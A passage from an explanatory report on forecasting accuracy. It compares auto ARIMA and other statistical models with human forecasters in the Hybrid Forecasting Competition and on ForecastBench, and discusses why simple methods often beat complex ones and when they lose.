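Beger and Ward analysed the forecasts made between 2 May and 2 August 2018 on 156 questions. Of these, 49 had an auto ARIMA forecast, 6 had a chart of past values but no forecast, and 101 had no suitable series. The human forecasters were volunteers and paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Some saw only the question, some also saw a chart, and some saw a chart with the auto ARIMA forecast. On the 49 questions, the average Brier scores (lower is better) were:

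| Forecaster | Saw a chart | Saw the auto ARIMA forecast | Brier score | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto ARIMA | – | – | 0.39 | 1,975 |
| Volunteers | No | No | 0.28 | 274 |
| Volunteers | Yes | No | 0.23 | 973 |
| Volunteers | Yes | Yes | 0.32 | 1,119 |
| Paid workers | No | No | 0.39 | 2,907 |
| Paid workers | Yes | Yes | 0.38 | 8,747 |

On the questions it forecast, auto ARIMA scored about the same as the paid workers and clearly worse than every group of volunteers. The overall averages, 0.32 for volunteers and 0.43 for paid workers, include the 107 questions that auto ARIMA did not forecast. Paid workers scored 0.45 on the questions without a series, which raised their overall average. Beger and Ward conclude that auto ARIMA did slightly better than the paid workers, but this is true only when its score is compared with their overall average.

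Even on the shared questions, the comparison is rough. The scores are averaged over individual forecasts, so questions with more forecasts count for more. People also chose which questions to answer and when, and a forecast made in the last week is easier than one made two months earlier. The machine was also at a disadvantage, especially early in the trial, when software faults led to missing forecasts, outdated series and data that had been added up wrongly. Its score of 0.39 therefore depends on the quality of its data supply as well as on auto ARIMA.

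### Event counts, two-answer questions and Iraqi oil

The results differed widely by subject. This table covers 42 of the 49 questions:

| Subject | Questions | Auto ARIMA | Paid workers | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict and protest events, three or five answers | 4 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Killings by Boko Haram, a Nigerian armed group | 2 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Hacking incidents | 2 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
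| Shares | 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Gold | 3 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Energy data from the EIA | 5 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| OECD statistics, such as interest rates | 7 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| OPEC oil output | 5 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Food price index | 3 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Conflict and protest events, two answers | 7 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

Auto ARIMA beat both groups of people on event counts. The sources for these questions list single events, so a forecaster has to add up the records to get a monthly series. Beger and Ward suggest that many people could not easily do this, and the human scores support their suggestion. On a question whose answers are ranges of a count, a person who spreads the probability equally over five answers scores at most 0.60. Volunteers averaged 0.79 on the conflict questions with several answers, so they would have done better with equal probabilities.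 These rows rest on only eight questions, however, and Beger and Ward warn that the differences may be due to chance.

On the seven conflict questions with two possible answers, auto ARIMA scored 0.61, worse than the 0.50 a forecaster gets by always answering 50%. It did well on the same kind of data when questions had more answers, so the model itself is probably not the cause. Beger and Ward suspect the step that converted the series forecast into probabilities for the two answers.

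Five questions were about oil production by OPEC members, including one on how much crude oil Iraq would produce in May 2018. The team used a different source instead of OPEC's PDF reports, and it put Iraq's output in the wrong answer range. Auto ARIMA extrapolated from that data and scored 0.25 on the question. Volunteers who saw neither the chart nor the forecast scored 0.11, and those who saw both scored 0.45.

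Other groups' scores contradict the impression that the bad forecast misled people. Volunteers who saw only the chart, which had the same wrong data, scored 0.07. Paid workers who saw the wrong chart and forecast did better (0.18) than those who saw nothing (0.35). Two of the volunteer averages come from only five forecasts each. The case is good evidence that a wrong source ruins a machine forecast, but it doesn't reliably show how people react to such a forecast.

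Over the whole trial, seeing a chart was associated with very slightly better human forecasts, and seeing the auto ARIMA forecast with very slightly worse ones. In Beger and Ward's regression, what people saw, the type of question and whether they were volunteers together explained about 1% of the variation in scores. The volunteers who saw only charts also did best on questions that had no chart, so they may have been more skilled forecasters.

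People did not gain much from seeing good machine forecasts. On ten questions, auto ARIMA had the best average score of any group, 55% better than the average across groups. Volunteers who saw its forecast scored 24% worse than that average, while volunteers who saw no machine forecast scored 13% better.

### The 2019 trial

The second trial had 398 questions, which stayed open for 87 days on average. Benjamin and colleagues recruited 547 paid workers for SAGE, and the competition's evaluation team ran a separate control group of 538 people on a platform without charts or models. One group of SAGE users saw charts of past values, the second saw charts with an auto ARIMA forecast, and the third could also switch models and adjust the forecast. The charts could display forecasts from auto ARIMA, ETS, a random walk and M4-Meta (FFORMA). SAGE offered charts and forecasts for 177 of the questions.

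The best of the 28 candidate models was the equal average of auto ARIMA and exponential smoothing (ETS). According to Benjamin and colleagues, it slightly beat M4-Meta and clearly beat more complex methods, including a recurrent neural network and a custom autoregressive model. It also needed less computing, depended on fewer software packages and was less likely to break. Auto ARIMA alone did reasonably well too.

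Benjamin and colleagues give no score for M4-Meta, so the size of its deficit is unknown. They have deposited the platform's data, including model output, in the public archive Harvard Dataverse, and a reader could try to calculate the gap from there. For now, the result shows only that M4-Meta, despite placing second in M4, had no visible lead on tournament questions, not that learned weights are worse than equal ones.

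The comparison with human forecasters covers 153 questions for which all the models had forecasts. Auto ARIMA and the average of auto ARIMA and ETS both beat the average human forecast. Both did slightly worse than the team's best method of combining human forecasts when that method was applied to people who had never seen a model's forecast. A few very bad machine forecasts, some of them on questions with known data faults, explain part of that gap.

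People and models did well on different questions. Across the 153 questions, the scores of the ARIMA–ETS average and the best human combination correlated at only 0.3. This suggests that combining them could help, because one can often correct the other's failures. The team found no feature of a question or its data that clearly predicted which of the two would do better. Late in the trial, they trained a random forest to flag machine forecasts that would do clearly worse than equal probabilities. Given one such forecast and one other, it would rank the bad one as riskier 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the task was to identify forecasts that would beat the human combination, the figure was 60%.

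### The cold-start problem

A team can choose between models by their past scores only after questions have resolved, and few had resolved in the first several months of the trial. Benjamin and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. They used auto ARIMA for every question at first and later switched to the average of auto ARIMA and ETS.

The scores are also very noisy, so even a full season may not be enough to tell which of two good models is better. Suppose the difference between two models' Brier scores on the same question has a standard deviation of 0.2, and one model is truly better by 0.01 on average. After 153 questions, the standard error of the average difference is $0.2/\sqrt{153}=0.016$, which is larger than the gap. Reducing the standard error to half the gap would take 1,600 questions.

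Comparing many models makes a lucky top score more likely. If 28 equally good models had average scores that varied independently with a standard error of 0.016, the luckiest would look about 0.03 better than the typical one. The small lead of the ARIMA–ETS average over M4-Meta could easily be luck. Its lead over the recurrent network is more believable because it was clear and consistent with the poor results of basic neural networks in M4.

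M4-Meta avoids part of the problem because its weights come from the M4 series, so setting them requires no resolved questions. The team still needed resolved questions to find out whether those weights worked well for interest rates, oil output and counts of attacks.

Forecasting from many past dates can help to choose between models, as well as to correct the width of an interval. For a monthly interest rate, 10 years of history give about 120 one-month questions with known answers. This works only if the history is correct and there is time to run the tests, and in the competition the team often had neither correct history nor enough time.

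### Adding models to human forecasts

The competition mainly tested whether a system with both people and models could beat one with people alone. Each side submitted many combined forecasts. SAGE's best official forecast had a Brier score of 0.3065, about 10% lower than the control's 0.3398. This forecast gave each series model the same weight as eight people of average skill, so the model dominated when few people had answered a question and had little influence when many had.

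The models contributed only a small part of the 10% advantage. Benjamin and colleagues rebuilt the combined forecast in stages. Applying SAGE's rule for combining people's forecasts to the control group's forecasts gave 31% of the advantage, and adding SAGE's own forecasters raised this to 97%. Adding the models last supplied the remaining 3%, or about 0.001 in Brier score. Some of the gain from adding SAGE's forecasters may also be due to the models, because many of those forecasters had already seen the auto ARIMA forecast.

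Another analysis covered only the questions for which the team had forecasts from its DCT ensemble, which drew on auto ARIMA, M4-Meta and a small neural network. The combined forecast of people who could see model forecasts scored 6% better than that of people who could not. Adding model forecasts to the combination improved the score by a further 2% to 3%. None of these effects was statistically significant on its own.

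Among the most accurate quarter of forecasters, those who saw auto ARIMA forecasts beat the control group by about 0.07 standard deviations on questions with charts. Average forecasters who saw model forecasts did no better than the control group. Letting forecasters switch models did not help either, and they rarely did so.

The models were more valuable when there were fewer human forecasters. When the team removed forecasters at random and recalculated the combined forecasts, the human-only combination lost much more accuracy than the one that included models. An organisation with a thousand questions and fifty forecasters would therefore gain more from automatic forecasts than the small improvements above suggest.

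A related experiment gives separate scores for machines and people. Huang, Abeliuk and colleagues (2020), in *Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation*, trained a neural network to weight the forecasts of SAGE users and of auto ARIMA, M4-Meta and a random walk. On the questions that had both kinds of forecast, the Brier scores were:

| Forecasts used | Network knows who made each forecast | Network does not know |
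|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.297 | 0.303 |
| Machines only | 0.318 | 0.319 |
| Both | 0.290 | 0.303 |

The three models together were 7% worse than the human forecasters, and adding the models' forecasts to the human ones lowered the error by about 2%. The gain appeared only when the network could identify which model or person made each forecast. Huang and colleagues give no separate score for M4-Meta.

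These figures come from fivefold cross-validation, so the network trained partly on questions that resolved after the ones it was forecasting. Those answers would not be available in a live tournament, so the results do not show whether the network can overcome the cold-start problem of having few resolved questions to learn from.

### Questions built from data series in ForecastBench

ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models' forecasts with people's. Its questions all have yes-or-no answers and come from two sources (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Dataset questions use fixed templates and draw on series such as share prices, economic statistics and conflict counts. A typical one is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given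 date.

In the 2024 round, 39 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments) and 500 members of the public answered 200 of the questions that the language models received. These are the scores on dataset questions, 7 to 180 days ahead:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median forecast | 0.118 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best language model overall | 0.138 |
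| Public, median forecast | 0.153 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 |

ForecastBench squares only the error on "yes", so the same forecast gets half the score it would get in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. The superforecasters' score of 0.118 on ForecastBench would be 0.236 on the competition's scale.

Karger and colleagues ran seven automatic baselines, all of which prompt or combine language models, so the comparison includes no time-series model. The only no-skill reference is a constant forecast of 50%, which is weak. For a question about whether a share price will be higher in a month, a random walk without drift also gives about 50%, so the constant is no worse there. Other question templates are easier for a time-series model. One question in 2025 was whether the Philippines would have more riots over 30 days than its recent 30-day average. A few very violent months usually raise the average,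 so most months fall below it and the probability should start under 50%. ETS or auto ARIMA with a suitable distribution would capture this, as would counting how often past months exceeded the average.

Without such a baseline, we can't tell how much of the superforecasters' lead over 50% required judgement. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, an article from Good Judgment, the company that employs many superforecasters, makes a similar point about temperatures. It argues that nobody would hire superforecasters to predict a city's temperature next month, because meteorological models do that, and that the real achievement would be to beat those models.

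Language models have improved quickly on these questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that by October 2025 the best model scored 0.101 over both kinds of question, after an adjustment for difficulty, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. On a preliminary ranking that uses only dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of superforecasters.

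The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the two sides answered different questions and the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment. Good Judgment adds that developers now know the templates and data sources and can prepare for them. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, along with questions that require quantile forecasts. Auto ARIMA, ETS and pretrained forecasting models produce quantiles directly, so they would be easy to include on those questions.

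The two kinds of question also overlap. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that "Will July 2026 be the warmest July on record?" counts as a market question, although a temperature series determines the answer.

An automatic baseline for ForecastBench's market questions is to repeat the market price supplied with the question, which is a random walk forecast of that price. Some language models have arrived at nearly the same forecasts on their own. Bastani and colleagues report that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, then the best language model on market questions, had a correlation of 0.994 with the supplied prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

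The rule is hard to beat. Dominus (2026) recalculates the scores as of 11 August 2026 in a forum post, *The Copier Line*, and finds that 442 forecasters did worse than the supplied price. After a correction for testing 527 forecasters at once, none did demonstrably better, although the superforecasters and one AI system came close. This strict correction could hide a small real advantage. However, the supplied price is typically 10 days old at the deadline, so forecasters had a chance to beat it by looking up the current one.

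## Why simple automatic methods are hard to beat, and when they lose

Repeating the supplied market price did better than most forecasters on ForecastBench, and averages of standard statistical models came close to the best entries in M4. Most explanations concern the data, which are often short, noisy and prone to sudden change. A rival explanation is that the design of the tests favoured simple methods.

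### Green and Armstrong's review

Green and Armstrong (2015) make the broadest claim for simple methods in *Simple versus complex forecasting*. They collected 32 papers with 97 comparisons between a simple and a complex method. The simple method was more accurate or about as accurate in 81 of them (84%). Complex methods had 27% larger errors on average in the 25 papers that reported the size of the difference.

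Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand and explain it. The number of variables does not matter, and averaging several forecasts counts as simple. This makes the classification a matter of judgement. For example, the average of auto ARIMA and ETS is easy to explain, but few managers could explain how auto ARIMA chooses its terms. They describe their estimate as crude and do not claim their search was complete. The researchers who wrote one paper disagreed with Green and Armstrong's reading of its results on neural networks.

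The size of the gap also depends on which complex methods researchers tested. In M1, the two simplest suitable methods did at least as well as all 16 complex ones, and their errors were 34% lower on average. In M3, the gap in the same kind of comparison was nearly 1%. Green and Armstrong suggest that by then entrants had learned which methods were hard to beat and had stopped entering the ones that had failed badly.

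A companion article by Armstrong, Green and Andreas Graefe proposed a "Golden Rule" of forecasting, which is to be conservative. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a Golden Rule?*, replied that the rule is good advice for the average case but that forecasters should not apply it automatically. They tested several methods on 998 long monthly series from M3. On series where the ranking of the methods stayed much the same over time, auto ARIMA's errors were about 35% lower than those of simple smoothing or Holt's method. Part of this gap probably comes from seasonality, because they appear to have used seasonally adjusted data for the damped trend but not for the other two. The damped trend was the most accurate method overall, and ARIMA came second on almost every group of series. Since Green and Armstrong regard damping as a trivial addition, the result counts more against choosing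 the very simplest method than against their general claim.

### Short histories and estimation error

A more flexible model can describe a series better, but the forecaster has to estimate its parameters from the same short history. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The bias bias*, explain the success of simple methods with a standard formula for expected squared error:

$$\text{total error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}+\text{noise}.$$

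Bias is the error that remains because the model cannot represent the true pattern. Variance is how much the forecasts would change with a different sample from the same process. Noise is the part that no method can predict. Brighton and Gigerenzer argue that researchers worry too much about bias and too little about variance.

Suppose a monthly series rises by 0.5 a month on average, and its monthly changes have a standard deviation of 4. The task is to forecast 12 months ahead. The noise contributes 12 × 16 = 192 to the squared error of every method. A random walk forecast ignores the rise of 6 over the year, so its squared bias is 36. A forecast with estimated drift has no bias, but the estimation error has a variance of 144 × 16 divided by the number of past changes. The third method in the table estimates the drift and uses half of it:

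| Past monthly changes | Random walk | Full estimated drift | Half the estimated drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 228 | 292 | 226 |
| 64 | 228 | 228 | 210 |
| 400 | 228 | 198 | 202 |

With two years of data, the method that matches the true process is the worst of the three. It becomes as accurate as the random walk only after 64 changes, or more than five years. Using half the drift works best for the first two lengths because it cuts the variance by three quarters while adding a small bias. This helps explain why Theta, which uses half the fitted slope, does well on short series.

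Real data show the same pattern. Brighton and Gigerenzer took London's daily temperatures for the year 2000, drew 50 days at random and fitted polynomial curves with 2 to 13 parameters. They repeated this 5,000 times. Each extra parameter reduced the error on the 50 days. On the remaining days, the error fell and then rose, and curves with few or a moderate number of parameters predicted best.

They also cite a study that compared two ways of predicting which customers would remain active. One was a probability model fitted to 40 weeks of purchases, and the other was a rule that counts customers as lost if they have bought nothing for a set period, such as nine months. The rule was right for 83% of clothing customers and 77% of airline customers, against 75% and 74% for the model, and the two tied at 77% for music customers. However, experienced managers supplied the cut-off period, so the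 rule included knowledge that was not in the model.

Errors from estimating weights shrink as data accumulate. Fildes and Petropoulos forecast the US gasoline price from past values of four variables, including the price of crude oil, and compared estimated weights with equal ones. With 24 months of data, equal weights were slightly better up to six months ahead and 5.9% worse at 7 to 12 months. With 60 or 108 months, estimated weights were better overall. The test covered one series over two years, so it shows only that equal weights can lose.

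### Shifts in level

Economic series sometimes jump because of a crisis, a war or a change of policy. After a jump, a model that pulls forecasts towards a long-run mean keeps pulling them towards the old mean. Suppose each value is 30 plus 0.7 times the previous value, plus noise, so the long-run mean is 100. If the constant then rises to 33, the mean rises to 110.

Without noise, the first value after the change is 103. The model then forecasts 30 + 0.7 × 103 = 102.1, but the next value is 105.1. The model's one-step forecasts stay 3 too low until the forecaster re-estimates the model with enough new data. The random walk's forecasts are 2.1 too low, then 1.5, then 1.0, and the error disappears as the series settles at 110.

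Castle and colleagues show that a forecaster can repair the model by adding its last error to the next forecast:

$$\hat y^{R}_{T+1}=\hat y_{T+1}+\hat\varepsilon_T .$$

The last error was 3, since the model forecast 100 and the value was 103. The corrected forecast is 105.1, which is exactly right. The disadvantage is that the last error also contains noise, which the correction carries into the forecast. With a noise standard deviation of 2, the expected squared errors are:

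| Forecast | No shift | Just after a shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 4 | 13 |
| Last error added in full | 8 | 8 |
| Half the last error added | 5 | 7.25 |

The full correction improves the forecast only if the shift is larger than one standard deviation of the noise. Half the correction adds little error when there is no shift and still gives most of the protection when there is one. In their version, Castle and colleagues average the last error with the one from a season earlier, limit the result to two standard deviations and add half of it to the first forecast. On the M4 data, this improved one-step forecasts from their autoregressive method at every frequency except monthly and weekly, where gains and losses were similar.

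Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, found that a rule using only the most recent data point forecast flu more accurately than Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from search data.

Lasting shifts in a series explain why fixed regressions and mean-reverting models lose to a random walk. They explain less about how auto ARIMA and ETS compare with it, because these methods usually difference a wandering series or give the latest values a high weight, so their forecasts also start close to the last observation. Starting there is harmful if the last value was a one-off spike. A spike and a lasting shift look the same when the forecast is made, so the forecaster needs outside knowledge, such as whether a strike has ended, to tell them apart.

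### Series that leave little to forecast

The random walk forecast is the best possible one for a true random walk, and many series are close to that. Take a series with one autoregressive term and suppose the forecaster knows its coefficient and mean exactly. The table shows how much lower the typical (root mean square) error of the best forecast is than that of the random walk:

| Autoregressive coefficient | 1 step ahead | 12 steps ahead |
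|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7.8% | 28.8% |
| 0.98 | 0.5% | 5.5% |

A forecaster who has to estimate the coefficient gains less than this, and may gain nothing if the coefficient is 0.98. Castle and colleagues fitted such a model to the logarithm of each M4 series and found that the coefficients cluster near 1 at every frequency.

The explanation is strongest for market prices. Green and Armstrong report that researchers have been unable to improve on the random walk for next-day share prices. They also cite a 1986 study of 15 weekly economic indicators, in which the random walk was the most accurate of seven methods on average and had half the error of the most complex one.

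A series with a coefficient near 1 can still be predictable. Hourly M4 series also wander, but their regular daily and weekly cycles make them much easier to forecast. Even for a price, a better model can improve the width of the forecast distribution, which matters more than its centre in a question tournament.

### The cost of choosing a model

When an automatic program compares many models on a short series, it will sometimes choose one that fits the noise. This made auto ARIMA less accurate in Ebrahim and El-Kotory's simulations.

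Petropoulos, Hyndman and Bergmeir (2018), in *Exploring the sources of uncertainty*, studied why bagging improves exponential smoothing forecasts. Bagging creates many artificial versions of a series, fits a model to each and averages the forecasts. This addresses uncertainty about the data, the form of the model and its parameters. They separated the three and found that addressing uncertainty about the model's form brought the largest benefit, and that doing this alone outperformed full bagging. The result favours averaging forecasts over selecting a single model. It also agrees with the combination puzzle, in which equal weights often beat estimated ones.

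Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Simple versus complex selection rules for forecasting many time series*, compared choosing a method for each series with using one method for all series and with averaging forecasts. Choosing for each series worked best within groups of trending or seasonal series and when the methods' relative accuracy was stable over time.

Even a sound choice of method may add little to a good default. In their reply on the Golden Rule, Fildes and Petropoulos selected the 224 series on which ARIMA had been the most accurate method on held-out data. ARIMA still did very well on later data, especially at short horizons, but the damped trend method did about as well.

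### Failures in live use

A method that wins on clean, archived data can still lose in a live tournament if its software fails or nobody notices that its input is wrong. The SAGE team valued the average of auto ARIMA and ETS partly because it was less likely to break than the alternatives. Green and Armstrong argue that people find mistakes more easily in a method they understand. Armstrong interviewed analysts at a large firm that had paid a vendor for a complex model of advertising and market share. The vendor had provided courses, but none of them could explain how the model worked.

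Complex methods may also take too long to run. In *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022) needed 20,680 minutes, about two weeks, to train 200 neural networks and forecast 1,045 monthly M3 series. The median of ETS and auto ARIMA took 78 minutes. The networks' combined sMAPE was 5% lower, but a tournament team whose data arrive two hours before the questions open could not use them.

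Pretrained models have weakened this argument because they run faster than auto ARIMA. Most of the evidence on software failures comes from teams' own accounts, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

### Did the tests favour simple methods?

*Kaggle forecasting competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2021) reports practitioners' objections that M4 had few high-frequency series and gave entrants no outside information, such as prices or which store sold a product. Critics of earlier comparisons also object that researchers trained machine-learning methods on one series at a time and compared them with well-tested statistical software.

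There is strong evidence that machine-learning methods forecast better when trained on many series together than on each series separately. In 2018, Makridakis and colleagues trained ten machine-learning methods separately on each of the 1,045 monthly M3 series. The best of them beat only Naive2 on sMAPE when forecasting several steps ahead. In the 2022 study, Makridakis and colleagues trained neural networks on many series together. The networks' combined forecast had an sMAPE of 12.27 over all 3,003 M3 series, compared with 13.04 for the median of ETS and auto ARIMA.

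Castle and colleagues tested the same point on Smyl's method, the M4 winner. They simulated 10,000 yearly series with 28 observations each and ran the method twice, once on all the series together and once on each series alone:

| Method | Mean MASE over 6 years |
|---|---|
| Smyl's method, trained on all series | 3.00 |
| THIMA.log, their simplified Theta | 3.41 |
| Theta | 3.86 |
| Smyl's method, trained on each series alone | 4.29 |
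| Random walk | 4.46 |

When trained on each series alone, the winning method lost nearly all of its lead over the random walk. The simulated series were independent of one another, so the method could not have used information from the future. But they all came from the same kind of process, which is ideal for learning across series.

Learning across series does not help every model. Makridakis and colleagues also trained a linear regression on the M3 series together, and its sMAPE was 16.99, worse than Naive2's 15.46.

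Simple methods may also lose at long horizons partly because of how they are fitted. On the 1,045 monthly series, the networks were 8.1% worse than the median of ETS and auto ARIMA one month ahead and 8.4% better 18 months ahead. Makridakis and colleagues suggest that this is because ETS and ARIMA are fitted to minimise the error one step ahead, while the networks learn to forecast all 18 months. To test this, they fitted Holt's method to its errors over 18 steps instead of one, and its forecasts became worse at short horizons and better at long ones.

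Average scores hide the fact that the most accurate method varies from series to series. Riba, Malan and Mudimu, in *Machine learning methods do have a place in univariate time series forecasting*, ran five statistical and five machine-learning methods on 300 M4 series, and each of the ten was the most accurate on some series. A statistical method was the most accurate on 52% of the series, but the machine-learning group had the lower average sMAPE, at 6.88% compared with 8.21%. These averages do not show that machine learning is more accurate, because they use the best method in each group for each series, chosen after seeing the outcomes, which no forecaster can do.

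Test design thus explains much of machine learning's poor record before M4, but not why averages of classical models still match pretrained models on long monthly economic series, or why so few forecasters beat a market price even when they can use any information.

### When simple methods lose

Before a tournament starts, a user can check for the conditions that favour other methods, using series from the sources named in earlier questions. A useful first step is the test Fildes and Petropoulos used to separate predictable from unpredictable series. The user forecasts from several past dates with a handful of methods and compares their errors on the values that followed. If the random walk beats the median method, a more elaborate model is unlikely to be worth the effort unless the user has information from outside the series.

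Methods that learn across series have an advantage when there are many related series, as in M5. To check whether the series are related closely enough, the user can hold out the last year of each one and forecast it twice, once with the series' own seasonal pattern and once with the group's average pattern, expressed in percentages. If the group's pattern gives lower errors on most series, a model trained on all of them is worth testing. The training data for every series must end on the same date, or the model may train on data from the period it is meant to forecast.

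Outside variables help if their values are available when the forecast is due. In one Kaggle competition that Bojer and Meldgaard review, entrants forecast daily visitors to 821 Japanese restaurants and could see reservations already made. To test a variable, the user can collect a simple method's past errors at the question's horizon and correlate them with the variable as it stood on each forecast date. If the correlation is $r$, using the variable can reduce the typical error by a share of $1-\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which is 5% for a correlation of 0.3 and 20% for 0.6. With 50 independent errors, chance often produces correlations of up to about 0.28. A common mistake is to use values that became known only later, such as the oil price on the day the question resolved.

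Auto ARIMA and ETS can handle only one seasonal cycle, but high-frequency series may have several. For hourly data, the user can fit a model with a daily cycle and check whether its errors are correlated with the errors 168 hours earlier. With 700 observations, a correlation above about 0.08 is unlikely to be chance and suggests a weekly cycle. A plot of the average weekday next to the average weekend day shows how much they differ. When there is a weekly cycle, TBATS or a pretrained model is a better candidate, provided that it forecasts held-out data more accurately.

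Noise alone is a poor reason to prefer simple methods. Bojer and Meldgaard measured noise by spectral entropy, which is low when a few regular cycles dominate a series and high when the series resembles random noise. All six competitions they reviewed had datasets with higher entropy than M3 and M4, yet models trained on many series together tended to beat models fitted to each series separately.

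Automatic ETS and ARIMA usually miss seasonality in two years of monthly data, but the user can test for it by correlating the 11 month-to-month changes within the first year with the same changes in the second. A correlation above about 0.6 is unlikely to arise by chance, and it makes the seasonal naive forecast and a pretrained model worth trying. If the history covers less than two full cycles, no test on the series alone can distinguish seasonality from a temporary rise and fall, so the user has to take the seasonal pattern from similar series with longer records.
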